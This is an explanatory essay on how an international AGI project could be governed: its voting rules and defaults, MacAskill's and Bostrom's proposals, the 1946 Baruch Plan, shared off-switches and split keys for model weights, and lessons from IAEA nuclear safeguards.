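Objections also cluster on the hardest questions. If 90% of measures are routine, with a 1% chance that any given member objects, and 10% are contentious, with a 41% chance, the average is still 5%. Consensus among ten members would then pass 81% of all measures, more than if every measure had the same 5% chance, but only about one in 200 of the contentious ones. The two-thirds rule would pass 36% of the contentious ones. Members could therefore reach easy consensus on budgets for years and learn little about whether they could agree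 to stop training a dangerous model.

A member can also use its veto to bargain over unrelated matters. For example, a government could refuse to approve a training run until the others relaxed their export controls. Members who expect this may stop proposing anything controversial, so a body that works by consensus can get little done even if its members rarely veto anything openly.

Treaty drafters usually set different voting rules for different kinds of decisions. CERN's founders, for example, required unanimity to admit new members. The most detailed plan for an AGI project also varies its voting rules by type of decision.

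### MacAskill's proposal

The philosopher Will MacAskill set out the plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries and four countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need its approval to train any model of their own with more than 10^27 FLOP.

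Countries vote according to their shares. The United States gets 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders get 15% between them. MacAskill reserves another 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that verifiably refrain from unauthorised frontier training and do not attack members. These countries split half of the 10% equally and half in proportion to population. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries can vote.

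Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. They include:

- which company develops the model
- limits on the values and instructions that developers train into it
- when to deploy the model or release its weights
- whom to exclude from membership
- amendments to the treaty, and its enforcement.

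The table shows what different groups could do if every share carried a vote and the eight smaller founders held equal amounts.

| Group | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Can pass or block | Can block |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | Can pass or block | Can pass or block |
| United States and five other founders | about 61% | Can pass or block | Can block; needs about 5 more points to pass |
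| Every country except the United States | 48% | Can do neither | Can block |
| Four founders other than the United States | about 7.5% | Can do neither | Can block |
| All non-founders together | 33% | Can do neither | Can do neither |

Four small founders could therefore block a deployment that the United States wanted, despite having few votes, because only five founders would remain in favour. The non-founders could not block it even if they all voted together, because their combined share would be a third of a percentage point short of the required third. Nobody can outvote the United States on anything, and since enforcement is a major decision, the United States could also veto action against itself.

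The table assumes that every share votes, but MacAskill gives companies and individuals no votes and does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total when members calculate a two-thirds majority. This matters because, if those shares do not count, each one that a company buys increases the American share of the vote. If companies held the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority on its own. Company holdings of 22% would be enough. Unsold shares would have the same effect in the project's early years if they did not count either.

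The effect is even stronger if the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries no votes. That seems likely for non-members, because MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If the total excludes that 10%, company holdings of just 12% would give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

Shares without votes that still count toward the total have the opposite effect, because they act as permanent votes against every measure. If companies held 23% without votes and the reserved 10% also had none, a major decision would need the United States and all eight other founders. Each founder would have a veto, and the project would be close to deciding by consensus.

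If shares without votes are excluded from the count, the requirement that six founders agree may be the only check on American power. MacAskill includes this requirement in his main proposal but omits it from the draft treaty in his appendix, where major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. Adopting the appendix as written might give the United States control of every decision, including amendments to the treaty. The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill describes the paper as closer to work in progress than a finished publication and expects many of its details to be wrong.

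MacAskill accepts American dominance because he thinks Washington would refuse anything less, and because the likely alternative is an AGI that the United States controls alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a few major decisions while the United States makes the daily ones. This works only if the major decisions include the dangerous ones, and starting a training run is not among them. Two-thirds of the votes would have to approve a scaling policy, a set of safety conditions that developers must meet as their models become more capable. Within that policy, the United States could apparently decide alone when to train. MacAskill does not say whether training could go ahead if the members failed to agree on a policy.

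### What happens when members cannot agree

Every voting rule has a default, the outcome when no proposal gets enough votes. In an AI project, training might stop until members vote to continue, or continue until they vote to stop. The choice of default can matter more than the size of the majority required.

Tests of a half-trained model might reveal a danger that makes seven of a project's nine members want to pause. If training continues by default and a pause needs consensus, the other two members can keep it going. Any one of the seven can keep training stopped if it instead stops by default and needs consensus to resume.

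The default also affects which compromises members will accept, because a government has no reason to accept a proposal it likes less than deadlock. Suppose the leading country values continued training at 70, slower training with extra tests at 60, and a complete stop at 20. A country that is behind values the same outcomes at 10, 40 and 30. If deadlock means that training continues, the leader rejects the slower option, because it prefers 70 to 60. Changing the default to a stop, without changing either country's preferences or voting power, leads both to accept the slower option, because the leader prefers 60 to 20 and the other country prefers 40 to 30.

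A rule that the project continues when members deadlock favours the country that is ahead and whoever runs the project day to day. A rule that it stops protects members who fear the model, but it also helps any member with a secret programme at home, which could block every vote to resume while its own engineers caught up. Countries outside the project would also gain, because a long deadlock could use up the members' lead. Stopping by default is therefore safe for members only if they can check what others are doing.

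The project needs a voting rule that does not constantly halt training. If ten members had to renew permission to train every three months by consensus, and each objected independently 5% of the time, the project would have only a 13% chance of getting through a year without a stoppage. With a two-thirds rule, the chance would be more than 99%.

Members could sensibly set different defaults for different decisions. Releasing a model's weights should require a positive vote, because members cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas they can shut down a deployed model that turns out to be dangerous. Starting a much larger training run should also require a positive vote, because a member might steal the resulting model. Maintenance and safety testing could continue unless members voted to stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial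 Superintelligence* (2025) applies a default of stopping to the whole world, with a draft treaty under which nobody would develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they could do so safely.

### The veto dispute of 1946

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar questions when they discussed international control of nuclear weapons. In December 1945 their foreign ministers and Britain's agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. A country that expects to be in the minority has good reason to distrust majority rule. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States, whereas the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

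Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, presented his plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system of control was working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

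In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch justified this last point by the need for speed. He thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Compliance checks would come later, the veto would remain, and each country would set penalties in its own law.

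Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Baruch's plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto". The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States could then have abandoned the process having given up little. Gromyko's plan would have put the United States in the weaker position by having it destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Each government had proposed a sequence that would leave it better off if the process stopped halfway.

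The open argument about the veto attracted more attention but probably mattered less. According to a United Nations record, Gromyko agreed that violators should be punished, so the dispute was over who would decide. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction if the agreement broke down would be the threat of war. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* made a similar point during the negotiations, arguing that a country prepared to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment. Baruch said in October that the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included a veto, as the Ashburton Guardian's *United States’ Stand* (1946) reported.

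On 30 December the commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Ten votes out of twelve would satisfy any two-thirds rule, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council and was building its own bomb. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons either.

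After the deadlock in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union continued their nuclear weapons programs. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Neither government had been under much pressure to compromise, because the deadlock let the United States keep its monopoly for a while and gave the Soviet Union time to build its own bomb.

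Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the negotiations had more than enough reasons to fail, which suggests that a better voting rule would not have made them succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side. A default that required both countries to stop making bombs during the talks would have created more pressure to agree, but neither would have accepted it. Negotiators for an AI project would begin with the same problem, because both countries can keep training models until they sign a treaty.

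The dispute also bears on MacAskill's plan, which lets the United States veto enforcement against itself. Excluding the accused country from the vote would formally remove that veto. Without the United States, a two-thirds majority would require 32 of the remaining 48 votes and six of the other eight founders. But a government strong enough to seize the project might ignore the result. Penalties that return automatically unless members vote to lift them would at least not require the other members to win a vote first.

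### A coalition without China as a founder

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it. He thinks a small group would reach agreement faster, and the Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing secrets. A small group would also make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments than a project run by the United Nations, and would be less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. It would pool more resources than a purely American project and might have a larger lead, which would leave more time to pause if something went wrong.

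He also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to slide into dictatorship than a single democracy. Each government would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and few democratic leaders want to become autocrats. As the table above shows, those checks could block some American decisions but could not make the United States do anything.

The United States might join to share costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Other founders could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or build a rival system. MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States.

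MacAskill acknowledges that the plan has drawbacks. The founders would represent only a small part of the world's population, which he calls unjust. More governments would mean more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets.

The larger difficulty is China, which MacAskill would encourage to join as a non-founding member. He excludes Taiwan from the founders partly to make this easier. But even if China bought the entire 23% on offer, it would need more than another 10% of the votes to block a major decision, and it would have no founder's veto. It would also have to stop independent frontier training. If China stayed outside in good standing, its reserved shares would come to about 1% of the total, and it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models. Neither offer would give China much reason to stop building its own models. If it refused both, the plan would cut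 it off from AI-related trade, and the coalition would be in a race with it.

### A project that includes both powers

A project that included the United States and China as equals would bring in the two countries most able to run a rival one. It would also have a better claim to legitimacy than a project made up of American allies. If inspection worked, each country could slow down without falling behind the other.

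An international AI body that includes both the United States and China has some public support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call for "a consensus-based global governance framework". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in May that his company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. In July, 29 countries agreed to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

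None of this is an offer to develop AGI together. Xi and Lehane also seem to have different kinds of body in mind. A strict consensus rule would give China a veto, whereas American leadership would fit better with weighted votes. However, Xi may only mean that the framework should have broad support, rather than be proposing a voting rule.

Voting would be difficult in a project with two dominant rivals. Under majority rule, the smaller members would decide, and each power would worry about being outvoted by the other's friends, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Requiring both powers to consent would remove that worry, but any serious quarrel would then leave the project doing whatever its rules prescribed in the absence of agreement, perhaps for months. If the rules let training continue, the country that housed the computers would have the advantage. If they stopped training, the country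 that was behind could hold back the one that was ahead by withholding consent, which an American government determined to keep its lead would find very hard to accept.

Another objection concerns security. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could prevent espionage, especially if some of them had diplomatic protection. He also sees little prospect of the United States and China both closing their own programmes in favour of a joint one.

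### Open investment

Bostrom instead proposes letting rival powers buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In one version, a single publicly traded American company leads the work, and foreign governments and citizens can invest in it. He suggests capping any one country's stake at perhaps 20%. The US government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreign investors to sell.

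Shares would come in classes with different voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, each class A share carries one vote, each class B share ten and each class C share a thousand. Anyone might buy class A, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. If a company had 900 million class A shares, 99 million class B and 1 million class C, the class C holders would own 0.1% of the company but have about 35% of the votes. A country that owned 20% of the company, all in class A shares, would have about 7% of the votes.

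Much of this arrangement already exists, which is its main attraction. Investors, courts and governments understand property rights, so the model could start without a new treaty. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose seizure of the company. A rival government that expected a share of the profits might also race a little less hard, though Bostrom says investment on these terms would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects.

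He also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates about 0.96 for a nationalised American project, even if every American had an equal stake, and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and the second estimate measures only share ownership. Share classes with unequal voting rights could easily concentrate control of the company much further.

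Shareholders would also have little power over the host government. The United States could still block products, restrict exports or halt development by law, and it would be most tempted to break its promises just when AGI became valuable. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and making them run only while enough governments keep sending approval. Without a mechanism like this, a dispute among shareholders would normally leave the managers in charge and the computers running, which would favour the company and its host.

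Bostrom replies that the alternatives share many of these weaknesses. A joint project does not prevent rival projects either, unless governments also agree to ban them. If relations improved enough for such a ban, rivals might be equally willing to stop their own projects in favour of an American company in which they held shares. He concedes that China might close its own programmes for a joint intergovernmental project but not for an American corporation. That seems more likely, because a treaty could give China a veto that a 20% stake in a company would not. American law is another obstacle, because the US government can already block foreign investments or limit investors' voting rights on security grounds. Selling China a fifth of a leading AI developer would require a far bigger policy change than relaxing November's rule on remote access to chips.

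## Shared control of data centres and model weights

A vote to stop training or block a model's release binds the country that houses the computers only if that country would gain little by seizing them. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the other members could together block the release of a model that the United States wanted to deploy. But the American government could then send police to the data centre, order the engineers to carry on, and deploy the model anyway.

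As a safeguard, MacAskill's plan for Forethought would spread the project's data centres over the founding countries, with half of the computing capacity in the United States. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to off-switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill includes the switches and the encryption in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

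### Where to put the data centres

Spreading the project's data centres across countries limits how much one host can seize. If the United States seized the half on its territory, the other founders would keep the other half, along with any copy of the model there. But the United States might soon have more computing power than they do, because a large share of the world's data centres are on American soil and it could use some of those too.

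Training a model is harder to spread across sites than running it. Chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the weights, so developers normally put them close together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. A model with a trillion weights is a hundred times larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. If they cannot, the largest training run has to take place in one country, whose government could then take the whole unfinished model. Members could rotate the largest runs among several host countries, but they would have to pay for several very large sites.

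More sites also give spies more ways in. If each site had an independent 5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, three sites would have a 14% chance of at least one leak, and ten sites a 40% chance. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence, favours concentrating chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them more easily and other countries could destroy them if a government kept breaking the treaty. A joint project also risks having a site seized, so a few large sites in different countries may be a reasonable compromise.

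A host agreement like CERN's can also protect a data centre. Estonia signed the first "data embassy" agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017 and keeps its land, population and business registers in a data centre there, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*. Bloomberg Law explains that such an agreement would exempt the premises from "search, requisition, attachment or execution" and oblige the host to protect them from intrusion. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* calls this a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control. The bet is fairly safe in Luxembourg because it has little use for Estonia's registers, but a country that hosted AGI would have a much stronger reason to break its promise.

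Other countries might also attack the sites. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that data centres are hard to hide and extremely expensive to defend, and that spreading them out can put computing that armed forces rely on in neutral countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that American plans for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would place important strategic assets in a volatile region. Members choosing a site would therefore have to consider who might attack the host as well as whether they could trust it.

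### Off-switches that several governments hold

The simplest way to shut down a data centre is to cut its power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a data centre without grid or backup power cannot be training a model, and that outsiders could probably confirm this from its power draw. But someone has to cut the power, and if the host has seized the building, it controls who can reach the switch.

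*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a project run by the US government alone should air-gap its data centres, meaning cut them off from outside networks, so that nobody can steal the weights remotely. An air gap also rules out a remote shutdown device, so the President would order a halt through a designated person inside the project. This could work for one government, but in a joint project the host's police could arrest that person, and the host is the government that the other members most need to be able to stop.

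A chip that stops unless somebody renews its permission needs no shutdown signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip, which would work as follows:

1. Each block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a private key, which turns it into a licence. An old licence does not work because the block uses a new random number each time.
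3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

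In an air-gapped data centre, staff could carry the licences in on a storage device. They would also have to carry the random numbers out, which Petrie puts at about 10 kilobytes. He warns that a spy could use this channel to smuggle out data. If each of 100,000 chips sent 10 kilobytes a day, a spy who replaced every random number with a piece of the model would need 2,000 days to remove two terabytes of weights. But a decryption key is small enough to fit into a single day's output from one chip.

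Several governments could share the power to sign licences. As with votes, requiring more signatures makes blocking easier. If all nine founders had to sign, any one could stop the project, but if only six had to sign, it would take four refusals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider licences that need only one signature from any of several major states, so that no one could disable a chip unless all of those states agreed.

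MacAskill does not say whether each founder could use the off-switch alone. If each could, New Zealand would be able to halt a data centre in Texas, which would give it far more power than its votes do. He concedes that the United States might not accept such a switch, and suggests a weaker version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Governments could also use the signatures to enforce decisions about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority of the project's board to approve each major step, including the start of training, the first internal use of the model, and any expansion of its access to other systems. An international project could require new licences at the same points, so that the chips would not run the next stage until enough governments had signed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)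 describes a strict version, in which chips begin a training run only after all the parties have approved it cryptographically.

### How an off-switch becomes a weapon

A government that can switch off another country's computers can also threaten to do so. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give any single authority that much leverage. Sharing control of the shutdown reduces the problem but does not remove it.

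Aarne and Petrie examine chips whose operating rules expire after, say, three months unless all the approving governments sign new ones. Any one government could refuse to sign unless the others met its demands. The threat would be worst if that government had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then let everyone else's shut down. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. But with three blocs, any two would form a majority and could make demands of the third.

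Letting any one bloc extend the rules would solve that problem, but a bloc could then secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres after all three had agreed on stricter ones. The choice of who signs may not be permanent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an update could change how chips accept later updates. A group with enough signatures might therefore remove the other signatories.

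Aarne and Petrie propose guaranteeing some computing that nobody can switch off. Chips could always work in small groups, and could also run certain models that the approving governments had already judged safe. A hospital could then keep using a model it relied on while governments argued about the next one. However, a host that seized the data centre could keep using that model too.

Full shutdown is also a crude response to a minor violation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favours hardware that slows AI work only when necessary, because many threats do not require a complete halt and other users may share the machines.

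The length of a licence involves a similar compromise. With week-long licences, a host that seized the chips at a random moment could use them for three and a half days on average. Daily licences would cut this to half a day, but a one-day communications failure could then stop the whole project.

No government can buy such a switch today. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development, and calls multi-party approval of training runs "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype. Designers have not decided what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the most demanding mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. A joint project could move somewhat faster because it would need to equip only its own chips.

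The United States would be especially hard to restrain in this way. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and a government involved in the design could plant a way around the switch. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and he treats an attack by a state as a more ambitious case. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could unlock it just by planting a flaw in its own processor.

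### Splitting the key

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so every member can keep a copy of the file without being able to run the model. The members then have to decide who holds the key. MacAskill suggests splitting it among them with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which encodes the key in a line or curve and gives each member one point on it.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that the key is the number 7, and that any two of three members should be able to recover it. All calculations are modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The person who sets up the shares picks another number at random, say 5, and uses the line

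y = 7 + 5x (mod 17).

The first member receives the value at x = 1, which is 12. The second receives the value at x = 2, which is 0, because 17 divided by 17 leaves no remainder. The third receives the value at x = 3, which is 5, because 22 divided by 17 leaves a remainder of 5.

If the first two members combine their shares, they see that y changes from 12 to 0 as x rises from 1 to 2. A change of −12 is the same as +5 modulo 17, so the slope is 5. Subtracting the slope from the value at x = 1 gives the value at x = 0, which is the key: 12 − 5 = 7. Either of the other pairs of members would get the same key.

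A single member learns nothing about the key. The first member knows only that the key plus the slope equals 12 modulo 17. If the key were 3, for example, the slope would be 9. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so all 17 keys remain equally likely. As *SecureRouter* (2026) notes, this security is information-theoretic, so more computing power does not help an attacker. Real systems use much larger numbers. A rule that requires k shares uses a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1, so a six-of-nine rule needs a curve that goes up to x⁵.

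### Six of nine

Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, six of the nine founders must agree to decrypt the weights. If each holds one share of the key, the United States needs five partners to decrypt them. It cannot block decryption alone, because any six of the other eight founders can recover the key without it. Any four founders can block decryption by withholding their shares.

Under the voting rules, by contrast, the United States has 52% of the votes and can block any decision. Six other founders could therefore lose a vote on releasing a model and still decrypt it, if they had a copy of the encrypted file. MacAskill may have intended this as a check on American power, but the United States would surely notice it during negotiations.

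Splitting the key in proportion to investment would not help. If only the founders held shares, the United States would have 52 out of 67, or about 78%, and could meet a two-thirds requirement by itself.

The members could give the United States a veto without letting it act alone. They would split the key into two numbers that add up to it, such as 3 and 4 for a key of 7. The United States would hold the 3, and the other eight founders would share the 4 so that any five of them could recover it. Decryption would then need the United States and five other founders, which matches the founders' part of MacAskill's voting rule. But the United States could make the model permanently unusable by destroying its number. Under the plain six-of-nine rule, members could still recover the key after losing up to three shares.

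### When there are two rival powers

A project led by the United States and China would have fewer options. The table compares three simple ways to divide the key.

| Shares needed | Who can decrypt | Who can block decryption |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | Either power alone | Only both powers together |
| Two of two | Only both powers together | Either power alone |
| Two of three | Both powers, or either power with the third holder | Any two holders |

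A one-of-two rule, which lets either power unlock the model alone, offers no protection. A two-of-two rule requires both powers to agree, so a serious quarrel leaves the model locked. Under a two-of-three rule, the third holder decides whenever the two powers disagree. Both powers would have strong reasons to bribe, threaten or spy on the third holder, since it could hand the model to either of them.

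The members could divide the third share among five neutral countries, so that any three of them could use it. A power would then have to win over three governments instead of one. But however the key is divided, the members must choose between letting everyone else together decrypt the weights without China and giving China a veto. They face the same choice with the United States.

A decryption key also doesn't limit how members use a model once they have decrypted it. Two members who decrypt a model for a safety test could then use the readable weights to plan a cyberattack.

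### Protecting weights while the model runs

Splitting the encryption key among members protects a model in storage, but developers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it. If members also combine their shares on one machine, whoever controls that machine can copy the key and decrypt the weights again without their permission.

Members can each hold a share of a decryption key and use it without ever putting the shares together. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a system in which three sites each use their share to produce a partial decryption, and a central computer combines the three. In a test on medical data, the answers matched those from an ordinary calculation almost exactly. The system needed all three sites to take part, and it decrypted a few statistical results rather than an AI model. The same method could keep the key to a model's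 weights in separate pieces, but the decrypted weights would still be readable on some machine.

A computer can in principle run a model while the model's weights stay encrypted. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists this as one of two common arrangements. The other is to encrypt the user's question. *Cerium* (2025) encrypts the question but leaves the weights readable on the server, so it would not protect them from the state hosting the server.

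Running a model on protected weights is also extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one system, which divides the work among three parties, took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. The result also depends on all three parties following the protocol, which rival governments might not do.

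A more practical option is to decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that encrypts the weights before they leave the enclosure. Only approved devices could decrypt them, and trying to open the enclosure would erase the secrets inside. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a determined government, and its designers acknowledge that several technical problems remain.

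A thief may need to defeat only one such device to extract the model, which is much easier than unlocking enough chips to run a large data centre. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examined a random one in a thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if 1,000 had been altered, but only a 0.1% chance if one had. Random checks could therefore help to protect an off-switch while doing little to protect the weights.

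A host state that seizes a data centre could also arrest the engineers who maintain the machines, or order its own citizens to cooperate. If these staff could copy readable weights before the chips' licences ran out, the host could run the copy on ordinary chips elsewhere, even after the original chips shut down. Members could require staff of different nationalities to approve every sensitive operation, but armed police could remove the foreign staff.

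### What scientists take home

A member could build a similar model without stealing the weights. Its scientists will have learned how the project prepared its data, designed the model and fixed problems in training, and which expensive experiments failed. Locking up the weights cannot protect this knowledge, and a member that withdrew its scientists would keep most of it.

The member would still need chips. Reaching 10^27 FLOP, the level above which MacAskill's plan requires permission, would take 100 days on about 116,000 H100 chips, even at their theoretical peak. But the member might be able to train a smaller model on the joint model's answers, a method called distillation, which Ansari notes can produce comparable abilities with substantially less computing.

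The project could limit this by restricting how many questions each member asks and by dividing the work so that few scientists understand all of it. However, members would then get less use from a model they had paid for, and scientists who knew only part of the system would find it harder to notice dangerous faults or signs of tampering.

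## How nuclear safeguards work and what carries over to AI

Split keys and off-switches protect only the computers and weights that members have put into the joint project. Proposals for checking whether a member is training a rival model at home usually start from the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities, and conclusions about 175 states.

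### From the declaration to the Board

Most states accept safeguards under comprehensive agreements, which they began signing in the early 1970s to carry out the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state that signs puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards, and the agency undertakes to detect any diversion of a significant quantity in good time.

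The procedure starts with the state's own declaration. A new signatory must list all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). The state also describes the design of each facility and then reports changes in its stocks, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. It divides its facilities into "material balance areas", such as a reactor or one part of a fuel plant, so that operators can measure what enters and leaves each one.

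From time to time the operator measures all the nuclear material on hand and compares the result with its records. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF. At a reactor, where the fuel comes in separate rods and assemblies, MUF should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it rarely is, because no measurement is perfect and some material sticks to the pipes.

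Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container of spent fuel is intact, they know that nobody has opened the container and need not measure its contents again. Cameras and radiation detectors record movements of material, and some send their data straight to the agency. The devices authenticate their data and are built to show tampering, because the state being checked controls the building.

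Inspectors then visit to compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, measure a sample of them, check the seals and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for others, though it can make some routine visits unannounced. Routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance, and a state can object to any particular inspector. If its repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the matter goes to the Board of Governors.

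The model agreement also limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. For a plant that handles L kilograms of plutonium a year, the ceiling is 30 × √L person-days a year, and it is never below 450. A plant handling 8,000 kg could therefore face up to about 2,700 person-days a year, or nine inspectors each working the 300 days that the agency counts as a person-year. If the agency thinks its information is inadequate, it can ask for a "special inspection" of other places, but it must consult the state first.

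At headquarters, staff compare the state's reports and the inspection results with outside information, including satellite images, trade records and intelligence that other governments volunteer, and look for inconsistencies. A denial of access or a large gap in the accounts counts as a possible anomaly. The agency reports its conclusions to the Board every year.

The Board has 35 member governments. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly those with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, though the budget needs two-thirds, and no member has a veto. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against the finding. The Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council,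 where both countries have vetoes.

Under the IAEA model agreement, the Board can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material. This helps inspectors because a state cannot escape a finding merely by keeping them away from the evidence. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule, because a government that had trained a secret model could delete most of the evidence before letting anyone in.

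### How much material is too much

A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for manufacturing losses.

The agency also has to detect a diversion soon enough for other governments to react. It estimates that a prepared state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, one to three weeks if it started from pure compounds, and one to three months if it started from spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary sets detection goals to match:

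- one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor
- three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or a spell in a reactor first, such as low-enriched uranium.

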